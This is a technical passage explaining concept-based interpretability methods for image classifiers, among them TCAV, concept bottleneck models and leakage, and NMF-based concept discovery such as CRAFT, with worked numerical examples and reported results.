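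The contribution of a neuron-head pair is the neuron's activation, averaged over positions with the head's attention weights, multiplied by a fixed vector for that pair. One direction should therefore be enough to describe it. Using one direction per pair left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%. A neuron's total contribution mixes the vectors of 48 heads in proportions that vary between images. Using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy to 66.9%, and even four directions gave only 70.0%.

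The contributions are also sparse. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the same 20% of neuron-head pairs for all images and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of whole neurons.

A neuron-head pair can respond to something more specific than the neuron does overall. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. The pair's text description did not include this distinction. Its strongest word was "butterfly", and it had nothing like "clothing". The pair's direction was also much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Some pairs still responded to unrelated things, so splitting neurons by head reduces this mixing but does not eliminate it.

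### Models without a text encoder

DINO models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers do not share a space with text, so their contributions cannot be compared with phrases directly. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, solve this in two steps. Their software first works backwards from a model's output through its additions and other linear operations, stopping at non-linear ones, to extract the contribution of each component. They then learn a matrix fᵢ for each component's contribution cᵢ, so that the translated contributions add up to roughly CLIP's representation of the same image. The matrices minimise

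1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢcᵢ, CLIP's representation) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction. The last term keeps each matrix close to a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, a matrix could shrink a component's main feature and enlarge a minor one, so the text would describe the wrong feature.

The researchers checked the translation on DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. TextSpan can label DeiT's components directly, using the vectors for the 1,000 classes in DeiT's last layer. On average, only 18.5% of each component's top ten labels matched these direct labels after translation into CLIP's space. The share was 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with one matrix for all components. Some of the other labels were near matches, but a translated label is much less reliable than one from the model itself.

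Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components represent the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet, and that some respond to a property only in combination with others. They therefore score every component for every property instead of giving each component one label. To score components for "pattern", for example, they take the directions of phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern" and measure how closely each component's contribution along these directions varies with the whole representation's.

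These scores were useful even though the exact labels were unreliable. Ablating the ten most location-specific components in each of six models raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in every model, including from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, and from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2, which had little room to improve.

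## Concepts chosen by people

TextSpan starts from a component and searches for phrases that describe it. Researchers can also start from the concept, as Kim and colleagues did when they tested whether stripes affect the zebra logit. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), needs no text encoder or retraining, so it works on an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

### From example pictures to a score

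The method has five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. In a convolutional network, this means joining the lists from all positions into one long list.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
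4. For each zebra photograph, compute the sensitivity S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists the derivatives of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and the classifier's boundary is 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 5. The concept vector is then (0.8, 0.6).

| Zebra photograph | Derivatives of the logit | Sensitivity to stripes |
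|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score does not depend on their size, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the derivatives are the same for every photograph, so the score could only be 0 or 1.

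A classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random pictures, so a meaningless set of examples also produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This test eliminated a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one layer of InceptionV1. But with 500 runs the test can detect very small differences, so a concept that passes may have a consistent but weak effect. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the average would lie about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5.

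In InceptionV1 and Inception v3, the scores linked red to fire engines and huskies to dogsleds. They also linked pictures of women to the class "apron", although neither network had labels for gender. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. Ghorbani and Zou similarly found that a filter for people with visible arms was critical to that class.

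### Captioned photographs and eye scans

Kim and colleagues checked the scores on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different shares of wrong captions. When every cab photograph carried the word "cab", a network could learn to recognise the word, the vehicle or both. To find out which, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture.

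They then computed one concept vector from the pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, accuracy on caption-free photographs rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did the score for the picture. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two concepts that look nothing alike.

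The researchers also showed 50 people heatmaps of the same networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were. People identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They did not see TCAV scores, so the study does not directly compare how well people understand heatmaps and TCAV scores.

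Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this result. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

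### When a concept vector misleads

Researchers can often read a concept from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear classifier's success at predicting a concept does not show that the concept affects the output. TCAV's derivatives should detect such cases, but the concept vector comes from a classifier's weights, which suppressor variables can distort, just as they can distort pixel weights.

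Suppose neuron 1 carries stripes plus brightness, and neuron 2 carries brightness alone. The best way to read off stripes is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, so the concept vector is (0.71, −0.71). Suppose also that the zebra logit is −a₂, which is higher for darker pictures. Adding stripes to a picture changes only neuron 1 and leaves the logit unchanged. But the logit's derivatives are (0, −1), so the sensitivity is 0.71 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. Repeating the test with other random pictures would not help, because the vector would be much the same each time.

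Correlated concepts cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues note that the vectors of related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. Suppose the cosine between the vectors for stripes and grass is 0.6, and the logit changes only along the stripe direction. The sensitivity to grass is then 0.6 times the sensitivity to stripes, so it is positive for the same photographs. Since the score counts only signs, grass and stripes get the same score.

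Kim and colleagues address this by training the classifier to distinguish striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. The resulting vector shows whether stripes matter more than dots and meshes. ICON, a more recent method, tests many concepts jointly.

The results also depend on the choice of example pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed vectors for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from Pascal. Both sets of vectors predicted their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of only about 0.08. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but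 only 0.5% of those from ADE20k. Network Dissection also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset, such as "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks recognise classes through the concepts in their explanations. On a measure of how well a model can learn a label, the class "bathroom" scored 43%, while "toilet" scored 40% and "shower" 19%. If toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms, the network may not be using toilets to recognise bathrooms. However, the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on another network's features. A network could also recognise a class by combining several concepts that it recognises poorly.

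*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that someone who tampers with the example pictures can make an important concept look irrelevant, or vice versa.

### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for concept vectors, because its designers choose the concepts before training. The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into one score per concept. The second part, f, sees only those scores and predicts the class:

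prediction = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept's labels. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
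- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

One task was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB dataset from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The knee errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, in grades.

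| Model | Birds misidentified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds but did not lower it on knees. One likely reason is that radiologists use the listed signs to assign the knee grade, so the list leaves out little that matters.

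In the bird models, f is a single linear layer, so a species' logit is exactly a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept scores. Other methods only approximate this additive form. The knee models use a small non-linear network for f, so their grades are not weighted sums of the concept scores.

A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint model 48%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against several backgrounds during training.

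### Correcting a concept at test time

Because f sees only the concept scores, a user who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and get a new prediction. Suppose a model has two concepts and computes

- zebra logit = 4 × stripes + mane − 2
- horse logit = 2 × mane

For an image of a zebra in deep shade, the model gives stripes a score of 0.2 and the mane 0.9. The zebra logit is −0.3 and the horse logit is 1.8, so the model predicts "horse". If the user sets stripes to 1, the zebra logit rises to 2.9 and the prediction becomes "zebra".

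Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. Independent models benefited most because their second part had learned from true labels.

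The bird results are optimistic because Koh and colleagues assumed that experts make no mistakes and gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The corrections therefore came from a profile of the species, not from the individual bird.

Corrections can also do harm. In a joint knee model that gave the concepts very little weight during training, replacing the scores with true values slightly increased the error. The scores matched the concepts poorly, so overwriting them probably destroyed other information that f was using. Even in a well-trained model, setting a score to zero can be ambiguous. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of over 100 papers on bottleneck models, that zero may mean that the evidence is weak, that the concept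 is definitely absent or that nobody knows.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information about the class that the concepts do not contain, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives stripes a score of 0.99 for zebras and 0.90 for tigers. Both scores correctly indicate stripes, but f can use the difference to tell the two animals apart. A "hard" bottleneck prevents this by rounding each score to 0 or 1, while a "soft" one keeps the exact values.

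*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of using the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a digit is odd or even, in data that contains no 4s or 5s. The concepts are useless for this task, so if soft scores predict the answer better than hard ones, the extra information must have leaked. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested datasets whose concepts gave no information about a two-way label. Soft scores still predicted the label with high accuracy, while hard scores did about as well as guessing.

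Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. A model that relies on the concepts should then perform at chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in a label-free model, which takes its concepts from a language model instead of human annotations.

Leakage can also be measured for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

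Here I(ĉ, y) is how much the predicted score ĉ reduces uncertainty about the class y, I(c, y) is the same quantity for the true concept label c, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare three hard and three soft models. The hard models leaked almost nothing, but they were much less accurate on two of the three datasets.

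| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | ResNet-50 without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models scored about 60 points higher. They predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, but the extra points must come from information that is not in the labels. A user who read the concept scores as yes-or-no answers could not work out how the model chose the class.

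A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored close to zero because it predicted the class directly from the image instead of from its concepts.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It argues that a better goal is to keep the extra information from interfering with corrections.

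Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird data with only 22 concepts, comparing a model with a strict bottleneck to one with 500 additional unlabeled activations. The second model's training also included an extra penalty for predicting the wrong species after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. It predicted the concepts about as well, and correcting those predictions still improved its accuracy.

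The two models also gave weight to similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent corrections, but weaker evidence that the model remains easy to explain. The unlabelled activations have smaller weights, but together the 500 of them account for a gain of 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partially explain such a model, but argues that a strict model with the same incomplete list explains no more and is much less accurate.

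### Do the scores describe the picture?

A model that passes every leakage test may still not detect its concepts in the image. This is a particular risk with Koh and colleagues' bird labels, which give every training picture of a species the same attributes. A model could recognise the species first and then output those attributes. The concept scores would be accurate, but the model would not have used them to recognise the species.

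Alshami and colleagues took six models trained on the bird data and tested them on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a bird had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, below chance, and the absence of the old one in 50% to 61%. This suggests that they had memorised combinations of attributes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes another study in which models still output a value for a concept after researchers had completely covered the part of the image that showed it.

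Heatmaps give a less certain result. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM placed 26% to 40% of a concept's importance inside the correct part of the bird, while a variant called Guided Grad-CAM placed 53% to 68% there for the same models. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller, no method placed more than 10% in the right area. Some of the error may come from the heatmaps themselves.

### Bottlenecks without concept labels

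Labelling every training image with its concepts is expensive. In a label-free bottleneck, a language model typically proposes the concepts, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each one fits an image. A post-hoc bottleneck adds concepts to a network that has already been trained. Knab and colleagues found that recent work increasingly uses CLIP and language models. They counted two papers on bottleneck models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Most bottleneck models still use soft scores, and there is no standard test for leakage.

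*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents a post-hoc model called PCBM-ReD. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP's image representations. A multimodal model describes the images that activate each direction most, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them from 1 to 10. An algorithm then adds concepts one by one, each time choosing the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image representations.

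For each image, PCBM-ReD approximates the representation as a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, and discards the remainder. A linear layer with class weights w then gives

class logit = b + Σ uᵢ × (w · cᵢ)

where uᵢ is the coefficient of concept i in this image. The concept scores have the same form as in the earlier zebra example.

Gong and colleagues compared several models built on CLIP's version of ResNet-50. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

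| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP, no concepts | 88.8% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Original concept bottleneck | – | – | 65.1% |
| Earlier post-hoc bottleneck | 84.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

With the larger ViT-L/14, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% over eleven datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear layer without concepts. One of the largest gaps was on skin tumours, at 81.4% against 83.2%, possibly because general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe them. Thirty-nine volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher than those based on concepts that a language model had proposed without seeing the images.

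PCBM-ReD therefore removes most of the loss in accuracy, but high accuracy does not show that the concept names are right. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the original representation, it can very probably also separate them using scores for random, meaningless concept vectors, provided the number of vectors is roughly proportional to the length of the representation. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and enough of these sums preserve the information in those numbers, whatever the sums are named. PCBM-ReD uses only a few concepts per image, which limits this effect, but its coefficients are continuous and could still leak information that the concept names don't describe.

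The rating step may also hide shortcuts, because the language model gives low ratings to concepts that describe the background. In Gong and colleagues' example for bird species, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. If a classifier relies on the water behind a bird and "aquatic environment" is not on the list, the explanation cannot include that concept. The information about the water would have to disappear or end up in the coefficients of other concepts.

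## Concepts found by factorising activations

TCAV and concept bottleneck models are limited to concepts that a person or a language model has listed. To find unlisted concepts, researchers look for patterns in the activations that recur across many pictures, then try to interpret them. They usually use matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones.

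### Three crops and two concepts

Take many crops, which are rectangular pieces of photographs, run each one through the network and record its activation at one layer. Stacking the activations gives a table A with one row per crop and one column per neuron. The factorisation is

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, so V is the dictionary. Each row of U holds the coefficients of one crop.

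Suppose the layer has three neurons and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 2) for stripes and (0, 1, 1) for grass.

| Crop | Coefficients (stripes, grass) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Meadow | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Legs in grass | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |

For example, the third activation is (1, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1). An algorithm must compute the concept vectors and coefficients from the last column alone.

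Clustering cannot recover these concepts. The k-means algorithm assigns each crop to one group and represents it by the group's average activation. With two groups, the best solution puts the legs with the flank, because their squared distance is 3, compared with 5 between the legs and the meadow. Both crops are then represented by (1.5, 0.5, 3.5), so the explanation no longer shows that only one of them contains grass. If the class weights are (1, 0, 1), the true logits are 6 for the flank and 4 for the legs, but the clustered activations give 5 for both.

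### Clustering image segments with ACE

Even so, clustering was enough to find concepts that nobody had listed. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE, which works on one class at a time:

1. Cut each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar pixels, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and record its activation at a late layer.
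3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments nearest each centre. Discard clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures.

In Inception v3, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs inspected for that class.

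The third step removes meaningless clusters, but it would also remove a shortcut that appears in only a few photographs. The grey filling is another weakness, because the network was never trained on segments with a grey background.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel and colleagues, whose concept formula gave the stripe score in the zebra example, show that ACE and its successors solve the same problem. They all choose U and V to minimise the squared error

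‖A − UVᵀ‖²

and differ only in what they allow U and V to contain. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular concept vectors. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers. The table gives the constraints and the results for the last layer before the logits in ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The instability score measures how much the concept vectors change when the algorithm uses a different subset of the data.

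| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | U and V contain no negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| k-means (ACE) | each crop has one coefficient of 1 and the rest are 0 | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

PCA has the smallest error, as a theorem guarantees, but it is the least stable and uses every concept to represent every crop. It also finds directions in which the crops vary, so it can miss a dog's head that appears equally in every dog picture. K-means is the most stable but has the largest error. NMF comes close to PCA's error with far fewer active concepts. The methods ranked the same way on error in two other networks.

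The three crops show why the constraints matter. PCA cannot return the stripe and grass vectors, because its vectors must be perpendicular and the cosine between these two is 0.63. It can reproduce the crops exactly with two other vectors, but at least one would contain a negative number, which no neuron in this layer can output. NMF can return only the stripe and grass vectors, though their lengths and order may differ. This depends on the flank and meadow crops each containing a single concept. If every crop contained a mixture, other pairs of vectors could fit just as well.

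Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, had already replaced ACE's clustering with factorisation. Their method, ICE, factorises the activations before the network averages them over positions. They compared several kinds of factorisation and judged NMF best at both approximating the model and producing concepts that made sense to people.

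Relative errors above 0.5 mean that all three methods leave much of the activation unexplained. At the last layer, the full formula is

logit = b + Σᵢ uᵢ × (w · vᵢ) + w · remainder

where the remainder is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce. Minimising the squared error makes the remainder small but takes no account of the class weights w, so a small remainder could still affect the logit. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty to NMF when the reconstructed activations lead to different predictions from the original ones.

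### CRAFT

The best-known method based on NMF is *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). It collects the photographs that a network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the concepts behind wrong predictions are also part of the model. It then takes random crops of these photographs and enlarges them to the input size. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so the crops are more like their training images than segments on a grey background are.

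In ResNet-50, CRAFT reduces each crop's averaged activation from 2,048 numbers to 25 coefficients. Finding the best factorisation exactly is too hard, so the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed while it solves for the coefficients, then does the reverse, and repeats. It can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best, although results varied little between runs. For a new photograph, the algorithm keeps the dictionary fixed and calculates only the coefficients.

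The concepts for "chain saw" appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The same procedure, applied to a network with random weights, produced concepts that mostly reflected the colours of the crops.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts group crops with no obvious common subject. One likely cause is that a classifier's late layers represent different pictures of a class similarly, which makes the classes easier to separate. For example, if parachute canopies and harnesses are both evidence for "parachute", the last layer may hardly distinguish them.

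CRAFT lets users split a concept into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those activations. In a user study, participants usually thought a crop fitted better with a sub-concept than with the original concept. But the sub-concepts are vectors in the earlier layer's activation space, so their coefficients do not add up to the original concept's coefficient.

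### Importance from Sobol indices

A concept can be common in a class without affecting the prediction. To measure its effect, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a separate random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in the output when only Mᵢ changes, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers. The denominator is the variance when all the multipliers change.

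For the crop of legs in grass, with class weights of (1, 0, 1), stripes contribute 3 to the logit and grass contributes 1, so the output is Y = 3M₁ + M₂. The indices are 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for stripes and 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 for grass. Stripes contribute three times as much as grass but score nine times as high, because variance depends on the square of a contribution. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 3 would score 0.9 too.

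Sobol indices have the advantage of including interactions. If the output were M₁ × M₂, each concept would score 4/7. The indices would sum to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both concepts.

In their later framework, Fel and colleagues point out that any method for scoring pixels can score coefficients instead. TCAV's sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to a coefficient, and occlusion sets one coefficient to zero. At the last layer, occlusion and the product of coefficient and derivative both give uᵢ × (w · vᵢ), a signed score that can be added across concepts. Sobol indices are therefore more useful at earlier layers, where concepts can interact.

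### A heatmap for each concept

CRAFT also draws a heatmap of where a concept appears in a photograph. A gradient-based heatmap requires the derivative of the concept's coefficient with respect to each pixel. But the coefficient is the solution to an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate.

Implicit differentiation gives the derivatives of the concept coefficients with respect to the activation. At the best solution, the part of the activation left unexplained is perpendicular to every concept vector with a positive coefficient. When the activation changes slightly, the coefficients must change so that this stays true, which determines the derivatives.

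Suppose the first neuron's value for the legs in grass rises from 1 to 1.3. The stripe coefficient rises from 1 to 1.1, and the grass coefficient falls from 1 to 0.9. The new sum is (1.1, 0.9, 3.1), which leaves an unexplained remainder of (0.2, 0.1, −0.1), perpendicular to both concept vectors. The grass coefficient changes even though the grass vector has a zero for that neuron, because the two vectors overlap.

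Ordinary backpropagation carries these derivatives from the activation down to the pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM can then produce the heatmap, but they have the same weaknesses as when they explain a logit.

### The astronaut and the shovel

The CRAFT paper's main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". CRAFT found that two concepts influenced the classification, dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when they clear snow from a driveway. The network had apparently treated the lunar soil as dirt and the spacesuit's legs as ski pants.

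This explanation is plausible and suggests a bias in the training data that a person could check. But the dictionary came from pictures classified as shovels, so it probably had no concept for spacesuits, and the algorithm had to describe the spacesuit with the shovel concepts that fitted best. The result shows which shovel concepts the photograph resembles, but not whether the network represents spacesuits separately. Changing the trousers or the ground in the photograph would test the explanation more directly.

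### Finding groups of similar decisions

Importance scores for single images can also show whether a network recognises a class in several ways. Fel and colleagues do this with strategic cluster graphs. They calculate the importance of every concept for every image of a class, then plot each image as a point, placing images with similar scores close together. The colour of each point shows the image's most important concept. The espresso groups described earlier came from such a graph.

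Each concept has a prevalence, which is how often it is the most important one, and a reliability, which is how often the network is right in those cases. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. A pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40%. The graph also helped explain mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

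### Giving the concepts names

A factorisation produces vectors without names, so researchers usually name each concept by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients. People do not always see the same thing in these crops. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word for a concept or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

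Two methods from 2026 use CLIP to name concepts automatically. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) decomposes CLIP's image representations by applying canonical correlation analysis to pairs of images and texts. The analysis finds a direction p for images and a direction q for texts such that an image's value along p correlates as strongly as possible with its text's value along q. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

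Some of the weights in p may only cancel noise, as with suppressor variables. SCoCCA therefore applies the same correction, multiplying p by the covariance matrix of the image representations to get the concept vector.

To name the vectors, the researchers average the representations of labelled images in each class and compare every average with every concept vector. An algorithm then pairs vectors and classes one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For a new image x, they find the coefficients uᵢ that minimise

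½‖x − Σᵢ uᵢcᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |uᵢ|

where cᵢ are the concept vectors and a larger λ sets more coefficients to zero.

SCoCCA names its concepts after classes, such as "beagle", so it can describe how zebra-like an image is but not whether it has stripes. With 500 concepts, its relative error was 0.04 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and close to zero for ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 result is less impressive because 500 vectors nearly span the 512 dimensions of that model's representations. The explanations are also long, because classification accuracy was highest when about half of the coefficients were zero, which leaves around 250 concepts for each image.

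*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition, a method that explains an ordinary classifier without retraining it. The method names concepts first, then looks for them in the image. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". To locate each phrase, the method draws a small red circle at each position on a grid over the image and uses CLIP to measure how well the circled image matches the phrase.

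These similarities form a table S with one row per position and one column per phrase. The method uses S in place of U and solves only for V:

A ≈ SVᵀ, with no negative numbers in V

In the three-crop example, CLIP would supply the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the algorithm would calculate the stripe and grass vectors. Because the table of coefficients is fixed, the algorithm can reliably find the best fit. For a new image, the method keeps V and calculates new coefficients from the classifier's activations. These coefficients, laid out by position, form a heatmap for each phrase.

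Fixing the coefficients changes which vectors the method finds. When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn the coefficients too, removing the top concepts affected the classifier's predictions much less. This does not prove that the concepts' names are right. CLIP's initial scores were fairly even across the phrases and spread out only after the method had fitted them to the classifier's activations. Akash and colleagues see this as evidence that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts remain. It also means that a final heatmap can stop matching the meaning of its phrase. Repeating the experiment with unrelated phrases would show how much the names matter.

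Results on medical images were mixed. In retinal photographs, the concept "drusen-like structures" marked the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration. In skin lesion images, most concepts marked the border or the surrounding skin rather than the interior, where dermatologists look for much of the evidence. Removing these concepts had a fairly small effect on the predictions, so they had missed much of what the classifier used.

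### Layers, numbers of concepts and negative values

The user has to choose a layer before factorising its activations. Ghorbani and colleagues picked a late layer of Inception v3 as a compromise between grouping textures and objects well. Fel and colleagues compared the stages of ResNet-50 and found that both the concepts and the importance scores were generally best in the last stage. However, the last layer can merge concepts, which CRAFT tries to undo by splitting them.

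The number of concepts is another choice without a correct answer. ACE, CRAFT and Language-Anchored Decomposition all start with 25 per class. Unrelated things may share a vector if there are too few concepts, while too many may repeat the same thing and make the list longer to read. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water, all with similarly high scores. The network may treat these as different, or the algorithm may have split a single ocean concept. Akash and colleagues found that their concepts accounted for more of the classifier's behaviour as they increased the number from 10 to 50, but little more at 100.

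NMF works only on activations without negative values, such as ResNet-50's. CLIP's image representations contain negative values, so Gordon and colleagues added a constant to every number to remove them and include NMF in their comparison. NMF had a relative error of 0.43, and the average cosine between its concept vectors was 0.77, so the vectors were nearly alike. The added constant probably contributed to this similarity, since every vector had to help reproduce it. SCoCCA allows negative coefficients instead. It first subtracts the average image representation, so a negative coefficient means an image has less of a concept than average.

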